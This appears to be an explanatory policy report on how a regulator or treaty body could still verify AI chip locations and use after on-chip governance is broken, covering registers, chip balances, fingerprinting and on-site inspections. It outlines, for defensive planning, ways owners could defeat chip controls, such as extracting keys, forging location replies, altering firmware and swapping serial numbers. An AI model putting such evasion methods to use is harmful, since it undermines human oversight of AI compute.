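# Fallback verification for AI chips whose hardware governance has been broken

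## What is lost when on-chip controls are broken, and what remains

AI chips are processors designed for the very large amounts of arithmetic that artificial intelligence systems perform. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which supply the power, cooling and fast networking that let many chips work on one job. Training means building or changing an AI model, and inference means running a finished one. Training the most advanced models takes the most hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example of what a leading developer uses. Computing capacity is also measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, and 10,000 of them draw roughly 10 megawatts.

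Governments are interested in AI chips because chips are much harder to copy than software and data. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China, and several groups of researchers have proposed treaties to limit the training of powerful models. Either policy needs a way to find out where chips are and what they are doing. One proposal is to get this information from an on-chip mechanism, a security feature in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates it) that reports on or restricts the chip's location or use.

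Once an on-chip control is broken, the owner can forge the chip's signed reports or run the chip without its restrictions, and anyone who relied on the control has to fall back on something else. How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. A regulator enforcing export rules mostly faces smugglers and companies, while a treaty body faces states with their own laboratories and intelligence services. No government has yet built a regime on such chips and then lost it, so the evidence on fallbacks comes from proposals, small experiments, smuggling cases and the history of arms control.

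### How a chip's key supports the controls

The proposed mechanisms rely on digital signatures. A chip holds a private key, which is a secret number that should never leave the chip, and a matching public key that anyone may know. The chip uses the private key to sign a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A verifier (the regulator or treaty body doing the checking) can therefore recognise a particular chip over the internet years after its sale.

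A ping-based location check combines a signature with a time measurement. A trusted server at a known address, often called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

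Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply after 10 milliseconds. At the speed of signals in fibre, that round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds over fibre, or 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

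A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location because, as O'Gara and colleagues explain, congestion and indirect routing also add delay, and the relation between delay and distance varies from one connection to another. Using several landmarks narrows the estimate to the region where their circles overlap. GPS would be simpler, but its signals do not reliably get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

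For a signed workload report, meters inside the chip count something that tracks computation, such as clock cycles, and a protected part of the chip signs the totals. The verifier adds up the totals from many chips and compares the sum with what the developer declared. O'Gara and colleagues also describe more ambitious reports that would show whether a workload was AI training, or whether the training data contained prohibited material. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging.

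An operating licence also requires the chip to check a signature. The chip sends a request for permission to run, which it can sign with its own private key so that the licensing authority can identify it. The authority signs a licence with its own private key and sends it to the chip. The chip checks that signature against a built-in public key, performs the amount of computation that the licence allows, and then stops unless a new licence has arrived. In one design that Ansari describes, up to 10,000 small circuits spread across the chip would each check the licence independently, and together they would take up less than 1% of the area of an H100.

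The location check and the workload report both depend on a secret key staying inside the chip. The location check measures the distance to whatever device holds the key, so if someone has copied the key, that device may not be the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies protecting this key as the main security issue for remote location checks.

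### What exists today

Most on-chip controls are still only proposals. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and hardware-enforced limits, are the least mature.

The nearest thing in commercial use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia first described it in December 2025 as optional monitoring software that customers install themselves and that cannot change how a chip runs. A small program on each server collects data on temperature, power, errors and configuration. The two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, also support a signed integrity check. According to Nvidia, the chip signs measurements of its own state using certificates that trace back to the company, and an Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or fail, daily or on request. For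 the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the software offers monitoring but no signed check. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the software infers location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool is meant to let them verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls. At the time, it covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the tool covered roughly one chip in 200.

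Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip from working, and Nvidia stated in 2025 that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. If someone broke Fleet Intelligence, BIS would lose a source of reports but no power to intervene, since it never had that power. BIS would also keep an older method, because Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after shipment to confirm that its products are where they should be.

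### Three kinds of break

How much a break destroys depends on which secret or which piece of code has failed.

In the narrowest case, someone extracts a single chip's private key. Anyone with a copy can then answer a location check from the approved address while the chip runs elsewhere, and can sign any workload total. Every other chip's key is still good, so an owner who wants to hide 1,000 chips has to repeat the extraction 1,000 times. But the verifier may not know which chips are affected. If extraction leaves no visible trace, the verifier has some reason to doubt every chip that owner has held. This is one reason to value Ansari's proposed standard for governance hardware, which would require tampering to leave evidence, as with the seals and cameras nuclear inspectors use, but would not require the hardware to be tamper-proof.

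Key extraction is also the break to plan for first. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that the Nvidia security feature behind today's signed reports was not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. The party under suspicion has that access in both export control and treaty verification.

A leak of the manufacturer's signing key does far more damage than a leak of one chip's key. A verifier normally accepts a chip's public key because the manufacturer has signed a certificate for it. Anyone who obtains the signing key can issue valid certificates for chips that do not exist, and the verifier can no longer tell a real chip's report from an invented one. Reports from the whole generation of chips become unreliable, and even honest owners have no remote way to prove their honesty. A list of public keys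 that the verifier copied at the factory before the leak would restore part of the system, since an invented key would not be on it. This works only if the individual chips' keys are still secret and the leaked key does not also approve firmware, because firmware approved with the leaked key could make a genuine chip sign false reports.

When someone removes a licence check or a limit on use from the firmware, the chip can run without anyone's permission. It may still keep its key, and an owner who is willing to answer location checks can still do so truthfully. This kind of break may also spread more easily than key extraction, because altered firmware that works on one chip may work on every chip of the same model, whereas each extracted key exposes only one chip.

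Forged replies can also hide a chip's removal from the verifier. While the keys are secure, a chip that stops replying may have failed or been moved by its owner, and in either case an investigator can start from its serial number and last known address. An owner who can forge replies can move the chip and keep replying on its behalf, so the verifier has no missing reply to investigate.

### What survives

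Inspectors can still find and count chips after their on-chip controls have been broken. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology alternative to remote location checks, with international inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. They judge that this could start immediately and, more generally, that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. However, they assume strong political will on all sides, and a state that has just broken the chips' controls may be reluctant to admit inspectors.

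The serial number on the hardware also survives, as do invoices and shipping documents, and together they connect a chip to a buyer. Inspectors must read the number from the physical part, because a chip with broken controls could transmit a false one. A genuine serial number identifies a chip but not its location, so inspectors also have to compare what they find in the racks with a maintained register of which chips exist, who owns them and which data centre they are in.

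Chips also cannot work without drawing power and giving off heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 10 megawatts regardless of what its chips report, and almost all of that energy leaves the building as heat through cooling equipment that is hard to disguise. An off-chip sensor, a device the verifier controls and places outside the chip, can measure power or network traffic without relying on the chip's keys. These measurements show that something large is running, but they give much less information about what it is.

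The supply chain may be the most durable asset left. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies can make a frontier AI chip. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An owner who has defeated the controls on existing chips still depends on these companies for new ones. Frontier AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023, according to a figure cited by O'Gara and colleagues, so tracking them need not burden the rest of the industry.

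Small physical differences left by manufacturing may also still identify a chip after its controls are broken. Tee and Happel tested whether these differences could distinguish chips of the same model without any key. They rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips through a cloud service and ran a short program on each that makes the chip's many processing units race to update a shared counter. The order in which the units update it differs from chip to chip. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs matched it every time. A verifier would record each chip's pattern before sale and later combine the test with a timed reply.

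The result is promising, but it comes from only twenty-four chips, and the method would have to work on millions. Nobody has shown that the patterns stay stable as chips age, are transported and run at different temperatures. More seriously, Tee and Happel have not ruled out that an adversary could imitate a chip's pattern quickly enough to pass. Chips already in the field also present a practical obstacle, because someone the verifier trusts would first have to record their patterns.

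### Detection instead of prevention

These remaining methods all help a verifier detect a violation, but a licence could stop one. If a licence covers about a month of computation, a diverted chip (one moved to an unapproved place or owner) stops working within about a month, even if nobody has noticed that it is missing. An inspection can reveal that the chip is missing only at the next visit, and the chip keeps running before the visit and while somebody decides what to do. An export regulator can fine the seller or blacklist the buyer, but it cannot stop a chip that is already in another country. A treaty body can do little more than report to governments, which may disagree about the evidence.

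Losing the ability to prevent misuse matters only where the plan included prevention, which it often did not. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would use location data to direct investigators and find stolen or missing chips, with remote lock-down as a possible later addition. The US Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, also does not require kill switches or geofencing, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. If the on-chip controls were broken, regimes like these would lose a way to detect violations and could replace it with slower ones. A treaty built on licences would lose its means of prevention, and a secure replacement could take years to design and install.

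A cruder form of prevention remains at sites the verifier can enter. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that when monitoring leaves doubt about a facility, a complete shutdown is still reliable, because the operator can cut the power to every chip in the building from a single point. A shutdown stops lawful work along with the suspected violation, and it cannot be used at a site the verifier does not know about.

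### How to measure assurance

Comparing cameras, licences, inspections and power meters requires a common measure. Assurance here means the probability of detecting a violation of a given size within a given time, at a given rate of false alarms. A claim that leaves out any of these four parts is hard to use. The false alarm rate matters, for example, because a system that raised an alarm at every site every week would catch every violation, but people would ignore it.

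In an invented example, a treaty body checks 500 data centres once a month, and each check has a 90% chance of revealing that 1,000 H100-equivalents have gone missing. The body then has a 90% chance of detecting a loss of that size within one month and, if the checks are independent, a 99% chance within two. If 1% of checks at honest sites raise a false alarm, the body's 6,000 checks a year produce about 60 false alarms. If two sites remove chips that year, roughly one alarm in 30 is genuine, so the inspectors need a cheap second test before they accuse anyone. The 90% figure holds only for a loss of 1,000 chips. The chance of catching an owner who removes 50 at a time may be much lower or much higher, depending on how the inspectors count.

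Hardly anyone has measured these numbers for AI chips. For example, Ansari found no published study that gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power consumption. For now, claims about how well a fallback would work are mostly expert judgement, and it helps to check which of the four parts each claim leaves out.

### Three tasks for the verifier

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's work into three tasks. The first is to keep known chips within bounds, so that no monitored facility breaks the rules. The second is to ensure that new chips go from the factory into monitored facilities. The third is to find hidden chips, which already exist outside the verifier's view, if there are enough of them for a violation. The division was designed for treaties, but with small changes it also fits export control, where the bounds are a list of approved countries and buyers.

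Of the three tasks, a break does most harm to the control of known chips, which would have relied on signed reports and licences for much of its verification and must now use people and off-chip sensors instead. Most of the detail in the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed concerned this task. Control of new chips suffers least, since it depends on watching a few factories and following each chip to its destination, and a verifier can do both without trusting anything the chip transmits.

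An owner who hides a chip keeps it from reporting, so location checks and workload reports could not find it directly even when the controls worked. But the chip would have become useless once its licence expired, and breaking the controls removes that protection. Finding hidden sites then matters more, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. A smaller site draws less power, employs fewer people and looks more like any other building.

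The tasks also depend on each other. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the stock of hidden chips cannot grow, and the verifier has to search for it only once, when the agreement begins. The verifier would start that search with poor information. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to a specific company. Another 1.1 million are attributed to China without a named owner, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Less is publicly known about which buildings hold the chips, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them.

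## Rebuilding a register of chips and data centres

A verifier that can no longer trust what the chips report has to rely on a register of chips, owners and data centres. Ansari describes a register that tracks each chip from fabrication through deployment to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, and considers it feasible in the near term. Companies already hold most of the necessary information, but it is scattered across the files of chip designers, server makers and owners.

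### Correctness and completeness

A register is correct if every listed chip is at its recorded location, and complete if it lists every relevant chip. Nuclear inspectors use the same two terms when they assess a state's declarations.

Inspection works well for checking that a register's entries are correct, because each entry gives inspectors an address to visit and serial numbers to look for. It is much harder to check that the register is complete, because it doesn't show where any unlisted chips are. Suppose a register accurately lists 100 data centres, but the owner of one of them also runs an unlisted building across town. Inspectors could visit all 100 sites every week and never learn of that building.

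Visits to declared sites give some indirect evidence of whether the register is complete. If inspectors find a chip whose serial number is not in the register, at least one sale or transfer went unrecorded, and there may be others. If the same serial number turns up at two sites, one of the chips has a false label. An owner can avoid both kinds of discovery by keeping hidden chips away from declared sites.

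An accurate register is useful to an export regulator even if it is incomplete, because the regulator mainly needs to know whether exported chips are still with the approved buyers. A treaty that limits training also requires the register to be complete, because one unlisted cluster could break the limit even if every entry were accurate.

### Assembling a new baseline

Rebuilding starts with a cut-off date and the manufacturers' sales records. For every chip sold before that date, the verifier needs the serial number, delivery date and first recipient. It can check the designers' totals against their suppliers' totals. Each chip model uses a fixed number of high-bandwidth memory stacks, so a designer that understated its output would have memory purchases it could not explain.

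Chip designers' records often don't show which data centre a chip went to. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership explains that chip companies count a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker. The server maker's records must then link each chip's serial number to a server, and each server to a buyer. Each distributor and second-hand sale adds another step.

Owners complete the baseline by declaring the serial numbers of their chips and the site where each chip is held. The verifier compares these declarations with the sales records to find manufactured chips that no owner has declared and declared serial numbers that match no manufactured chip.

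Declarations from a few companies would cover most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone held around a quarter (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). The other owners are more numerous and varied, and include national laboratories, companies that buy chips for their own use, dozens of neoclouds, and the government-backed projects that made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

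A register of chip owners would not show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, so the chips they use would appear under Microsoft, Amazon, Google or another cloud company. The register would be enough to locate chips, but enforcing a rule about training also requires knowing who is running what.

Customs records provide a rough check on the declarations, because the exporting and importing countries normally both record a shipment. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, and a verifier can use it to decide which trade route to investigate. However, it does not identify individual chips, and customs figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing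 through a third country.

### What data centres already have to report

The verifier would get addresses and power figures from existing reporting laws, but almost nothing about chips. Under the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts must report to a European database every year. That threshold is about 500 H100-equivalents, at roughly one kilowatt each. It is low enough to include any large AI site, although one treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s.

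Operators report each site's location, floor area, energy and water use, and waste heat, along with general measures of server and storage capacity. They do not have to report the number, models or serial numbers of their AI chips, or who rents them. The directive also exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, which are among the sites a rival state would most want to see. The public sees only aggregated figures, so a verifier would need legal access to the individual reports.

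In the United States, local permits contain some of the same information. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes how researchers use these documents. A permit gives the number and capacity of the generators, and the application may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. But local governments differ in what they publish, and builders change their plans. The largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than their peak demand, so generator capacity can understate a site's size.

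### The chip balance

The verifier's main test of whether the register is complete is to take the number of chips produced and subtract those that owners have retired and those that somebody has located. The remaining chips still have to be found. Nuclear inspectors make a similar calculation and call the remainder "material unaccounted for".

Epoch AI has published the best public figures for this calculation. Its total of 20.2 million is in H100-equivalents sold through 2025, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as a number of chips. Newer chips count as more than one H100-equivalent (Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3), so the earlier comparison between this total and the 100,000 or so chips covered by Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is only approximate. Inspectors count physical chips, so a real register would need a separate balance for each chip model.

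| Part of the balance | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sold through 2025 | 20.2 |
| Linked to a named company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to Chinese customers as a group | 1.1 |
| Smaller or unidentified owners | 3.4 |
| In located data centres, March 2026 | 5.2 |
| Not in a located data centre, March 2026 | 15.0 |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a verifier could trace much of the 4.5 million without a named owner, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is reasonable if the named companies are honest about their sites, but too low if a state and its companies cooperate to hide chips, because a company named in the ownership figures can still operate an undeclared building. A treaty body would have to start from the 15 million H100-equivalents that had no confirmed address in March 2026.

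The share of chips that have been located has risen quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten used a figure of 15%, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated 26% for the end of March 2026, and its *AI data centers* reports 44% across 86 sites by September. The estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. These later percentages refer to a larger stock of chips than the 20.2 million sold through 2025. A small research group located these chips using satellite images, permits, company statements and news reports, with no power to demand records. A government with that power should do better, at least in its own territory.

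The data centres still missing are likely to be harder to find. Epoch AI has concentrated on the largest ones, mostly in the United States, and acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing capacity. One such site can hold tens of thousands of H100-equivalents. Searching for these sites from the outside is a separate problem from building the register, but each one found becomes a new entry.

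Errors in the total also limit what the balance can detect. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the confidence intervals in its sales data span roughly a factor of two. An error of 5% in the total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about a million, as large as the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten expect. A balance based only on public figures therefore could not reveal a hidden cluster of 100,000.

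Manufacturers' own records would remove most of this error. A factory can count chips exactly because they are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas a nuclear plant has to measure uranium or plutonium in bulk, always with some error. Timing is more often the difficulty with chips. Epoch AI assumes a lag of about three months between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. With a three-month lag, about that many chips from this product line alone would be in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation at any moment. Unless the verifier knows where those chips are on the cut-off date, it cannot distinguish them from hidden ones.

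A dishonest owner can also hide working chips by reporting them as retired. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from the stock, and it expects them to have little effect because most of the stock is recent. The effect could be larger for an individual owner. In a hypothetical example, an owner of 100,000 chips reports that 3% fail and are scrapped each year. If the verifier accepts the report without evidence, the owner can move 3,000 working chips to an undeclared site every year and its books will still balance. The verifier can prevent this by requiring owners to hand over dead chips or destroy them in front of an inspector.

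### Identifying a chip without its key

The balance depends on knowing that the chip in the rack is the one in the sales record. After the hardware governance has been broken, inspectors have to confirm this by physically examining the chip.

Serial numbers are the cheapest way to identify chips, and anyone can read them, but they are easy to copy onto another part. An owner who has moved 1,000 chips could leave 1,000 older or broken ones in their place with copied serial numbers. Checking the labels would miss the substitution, although an inspector who opened some of the servers and ran a performance test might notice it.

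A tamper-evident seal on a server or rack makes substitution harder because opening the seal leaves a mark. Each seal has a unique number or a random pattern that inspectors photograph, so a replacement will not match. If the seal is intact, inspectors can rely on an earlier check of the contents, whatever has happened to the chips' keys. But a seal is only useful if somebody verified the contents before it was applied. Seals are also awkward in a working data centre because technicians have to open servers for repairs, and each repair then needs either an inspector present or a record that an inspector can check later.

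Hardware fingerprints could identify the chip itself. The idea comes from research on online tracking. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna, Durey and colleagues, 2022) distinguished devices of the same model by small speed differences between the processing units in their graphics chips, using only the access a web browser allows.

Tee and Happel designed their test of 24 H200 chips for a verifier who fears that the owner will record an answer and replay it. The verifier sends a random number, called a seed, which changes the timing of the race between the chip's processing units and so changes the resulting pattern. They ran the program ten times on each chip for each of two seeds, which gave 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. In each set of ten, eight runs served as the reference and two as the test. They then matched each test run to the closest reference run and checked whether both came from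 the same chip.

Using the better of two runs identified every chip, but the test included so few chips that the 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends down to 98.5%. If the true error rate were 1.5%, a check of 100,000 chips would misidentify 1,500.

The test was also easier than checking chips against a register would be, because all 24 chips were in the reference set and so each had a correct match. An inspector would also need to recognise chips that are not in the register, which requires a threshold for how close a match must be. A strict threshold would reject genuine chips whose patterns vary from run to run, as a few in the test did, while a loose one would accept some substitutes. Tee and Happel did not measure either error rate.

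Fingerprints look more useful for on-site inspection than for replacing the remote location check. A 1% variation in the running time of the 2.9-second program would be 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal in fibre to make a round trip to a place 2,900 kilometres away, which is farther than from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. An owner who made the program run 1% faster could hide a move of the same distance. An inspector on site already knows where the server is and only has to establish which chip is inside. The inspector should disconnect the server from the network first, so that it cannot forward the question to the genuine chip somewhere else.

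Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who has learned to fake a chip's result on one may still fail another. The verifier would need to run all of them on each chip before sale, since a program written after the break has no trusted earlier result to compare with. For chips already in the field, an inspector can record a first fingerprint at any time. Later inspections can then check that the same chip is still in its rack, but they can't confirm that it was there before the first fingerprint.

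### Chips that move before anyone notices

A rebuilt register is hardest to get right for the period between the break and its discovery. In a hypothetical example, an owner defeats the controls in March. In April it moves 5,000 chips out of a declared site and keeps answering their location checks as if they were still there. The verifier learns of the break in September and sends inspectors in October.

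The verifier must first decide which old records it can still trust. If it does not know when the break happened, it must doubt every reply since the earliest plausible date, including those from honest owners. For some chips, the last reliable record may be that of the original delivery.

If the 5,000 chips are still missing in October, the register works reasonably well. Inspectors find fewer chips than the sales records imply, and the owner has to explain the difference. If the owner claims to have sold the chips, the verifier can ask who bought them, and if it claims to have scrapped them, the verifier can ask to see the remains.

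If the owner has brought the chips back before October, the count and serial numbers will be right. The new register will be correct and complete, but the verifier will have missed the violation. Any model the owner trained in the meantime will still exist. The only remaining evidence would be records others made at the time, such as shipping documents or the electricity company's meter readings. The site's power demand should have fallen by about 5 megawatts while the chips were away, but the owner could say they had been switched off.

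Inspectors rebuilding the register lack what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence from cameras, seals and visits that nothing has changed since the last check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, lost it for part of Iran's nuclear programme. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency's cameras continued to record in places such as centrifuge workshops, but Iran kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras.

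The agency could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. But it reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), main centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it could not restore this knowledge. The agency could establish a new baseline, but it expected this to take considerable time and to carry some uncertainty, which would grow the longer the gap lasted. Centrifuges are a close parallel to AI chips, since both are manufactured objects that an owner can move and install in an ordinary-looking building.

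Even a new baseline requires access, which Iran later restricted further. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors had not returned to any of them by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, without letting the IAEA inspect it. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A state can therefore add an entry to a register while leaving the verifier unable to check whether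 it is correct.

Iran builds its own centrifuges, so a gap in IAEA monitoring leaves outsiders unsure how many exist. Most countries import their AI chips, so a chip verifier could consult manufacturers' records held abroad, where the importing state cannot alter them. The important exception is China, where Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power by April 2026, at least on paper specifications, according to Epoch AI. To rebuild a register for China, a treaty body would need access to Chinese factories to establish the starting total and to Chinese data centres to count the chips.

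## On-site inspections: counting chips and keeping them in place

A register lists the site where each chip should be, but someone still has to check that the chip is there. Once the chips' hardware governance has been broken, sending inspectors may be the only reliable way to do this.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about how to check where exported chips are. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five types of method: physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, such as GPS and the ping-based location check. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were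 also not verifiable or accurate enough.

Breaking a chip's hardware governance rules out ping-based checks, leaving physical inspection as the only usable method. CSET had recommended inspections as a supplement to ping-based checks, which were more cost-effective in its simulations.

Broken hardware governance also makes it harder to decide where to send inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) suggests starting with delay-based location checks and following up with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Forged replies would hide problems from the location checks, so the verifier would have to choose sites at random or from other evidence, such as shipping records.

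Video inspection, in which an auditor directs someone at the site to carry a camera through the building, is cheaper than a visit. Avellar warns that the owner could stage the scene or use AI to create a synthetic feed. A genuine feed could also come from the wrong building. The auditor can ask the person to open a particular server and show its label, but the video doesn't show whether the server is in Malaysia or Shenzhen.

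In a mail-in inspection, the owner sends selected chips to the inspector, who can examine them much more closely than over video. However, a chip's arrival proves only that the owner could get hold of it. An owner could fetch a diverted chip from another country, mail it from the approved address and later send it back. A short deadline would make this harder. So would asking for many chips at once, but honest owners would then lose the use of those chips for days.

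### Routine visits, challenge inspections and continuous monitoring

On a routine visit, inspectors go to a declared site, meaning a data centre whose operator has reported it and its chips to the verifier, and compare what they find with the register. In a challenge inspection, they go at short notice to a place the verifier suspects, whether or not it has been declared. Under continuous monitoring, the verifier keeps cameras, and sometimes staff, at a site to watch the racks and exits between visits.

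Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology scheme that starts with routine visits to check a random sample of the expected chips. They would add cameras and perimeter controls if visits were too infrequent to catch an owner moving chips and using them between inspections. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much broader access. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the monitored chips, while the parties developed tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that would allow fewer inspections. Challenge inspections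 would help locate unreported chips. If the on-chip mechanisms later failed, the treaty body could resume ongoing physical inspection, provided it had kept the right of access and enough trained inspectors.

Avellar considers on-site inspections effective for export controls but too labour-intensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. BIS, the exporting company or an independent auditor accredited by BIS could carry them out, although no accreditation system exists yet. An exporter such as Nvidia may lose a customer if its own inspectors find that chips have been diverted, so a regulator would have reason to repeat some of its checks.

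### One visit, step by step

No treaty body has yet inspected data centres to count AI chips, so the procedure has to come from proposals and from nuclear and missile inspections. Suppose a team plans to visit a declared site with 100,000 chips.

The team first gives notice. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, has a useful rule for this. Inspectors arrived in the country before naming the site they wanted to see. The host then had one hour to stop removing missiles and related equipment from the site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. A chip agreement would also need to stop deliveries to the site during this period, because an owner might be trying to bring chips back before the inspectors arrive.

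Inspectors need access to every room that could hold chips. Operators can cover screens and unrelated equipment to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still see the racks. The inspectors compare the layout with the floor plan and count the servers.

The inspectors then choose which chips to examine, using the register and their own source of random numbers. They should do this only after they arrive, since an operator who knew the selection in advance could make sure that those chips were present. They need to pick some serial numbers from the register and ask to see the chips, which can reveal missing ones. They also need to pick some positions in the racks and look up the serial numbers of the chips there, which can reveal chips that the register does not list.

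For each selected chip, a technician switches off and opens the server, and an inspector reads the serial number from the hardware. A match is evidence that the owner still has the chip. The inspector also looks for signs of tampering and, if a trusted reference exists, can compare the chip's hardware fingerprint with it.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) included a tamper check because he expected that a determined owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's security. He argued that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. An inspection may therefore be how the verifier first learns that a chip's security has been broken. But if the owner used a leaked signing key to load altered firmware, there may be no physical damage.

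Once a server has passed, the inspector closes it and applies a tamper-evident seal. Finally, the team writes a report listing the chips checked, any discrepancies and the operator's explanations.

The operator needs a chance to explain because honest sites will also have discrepancies. Suppose 0.5% of the chips at an honest site are away for repair at any time and the register does not yet show this. A random check of 300 chips would then find at least one missing about 78% of the time. If a single missing chip counted as a violation, the verifier would accuse most honest operators. The verifier could instead give the operator a day or two to produce the chip or its repair record, and refer the case for investigation only if the operator could not, which would be a better rule.

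Shavit also suggests moving the selected chips to a neutral site for inspection, after removing sensitive parts such as storage. Owners who do not want foreign inspectors in their data centres might prefer this. Inspectors can check a chip's condition and ownership this way, but the method shares a weakness with mail-in inspection: they do not see where the chip came from.

### How many chips to check

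Inspectors can detect a large loss without checking every chip. Let N be the number of chips that should be at the site, d the number missing and n the number the inspectors select at random. The probability that the sample includes at least one missing chip is

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that happen to contain only chips that are present. When the sample is a small part of the total, the probability is roughly 1 − (1 − d/N)^n.

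For a site with 100,000 chips, these are the approximate numbers of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection:

| Chips missing | Share of the site | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,950 |
| 16 | 0.016% | 17,100 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 |

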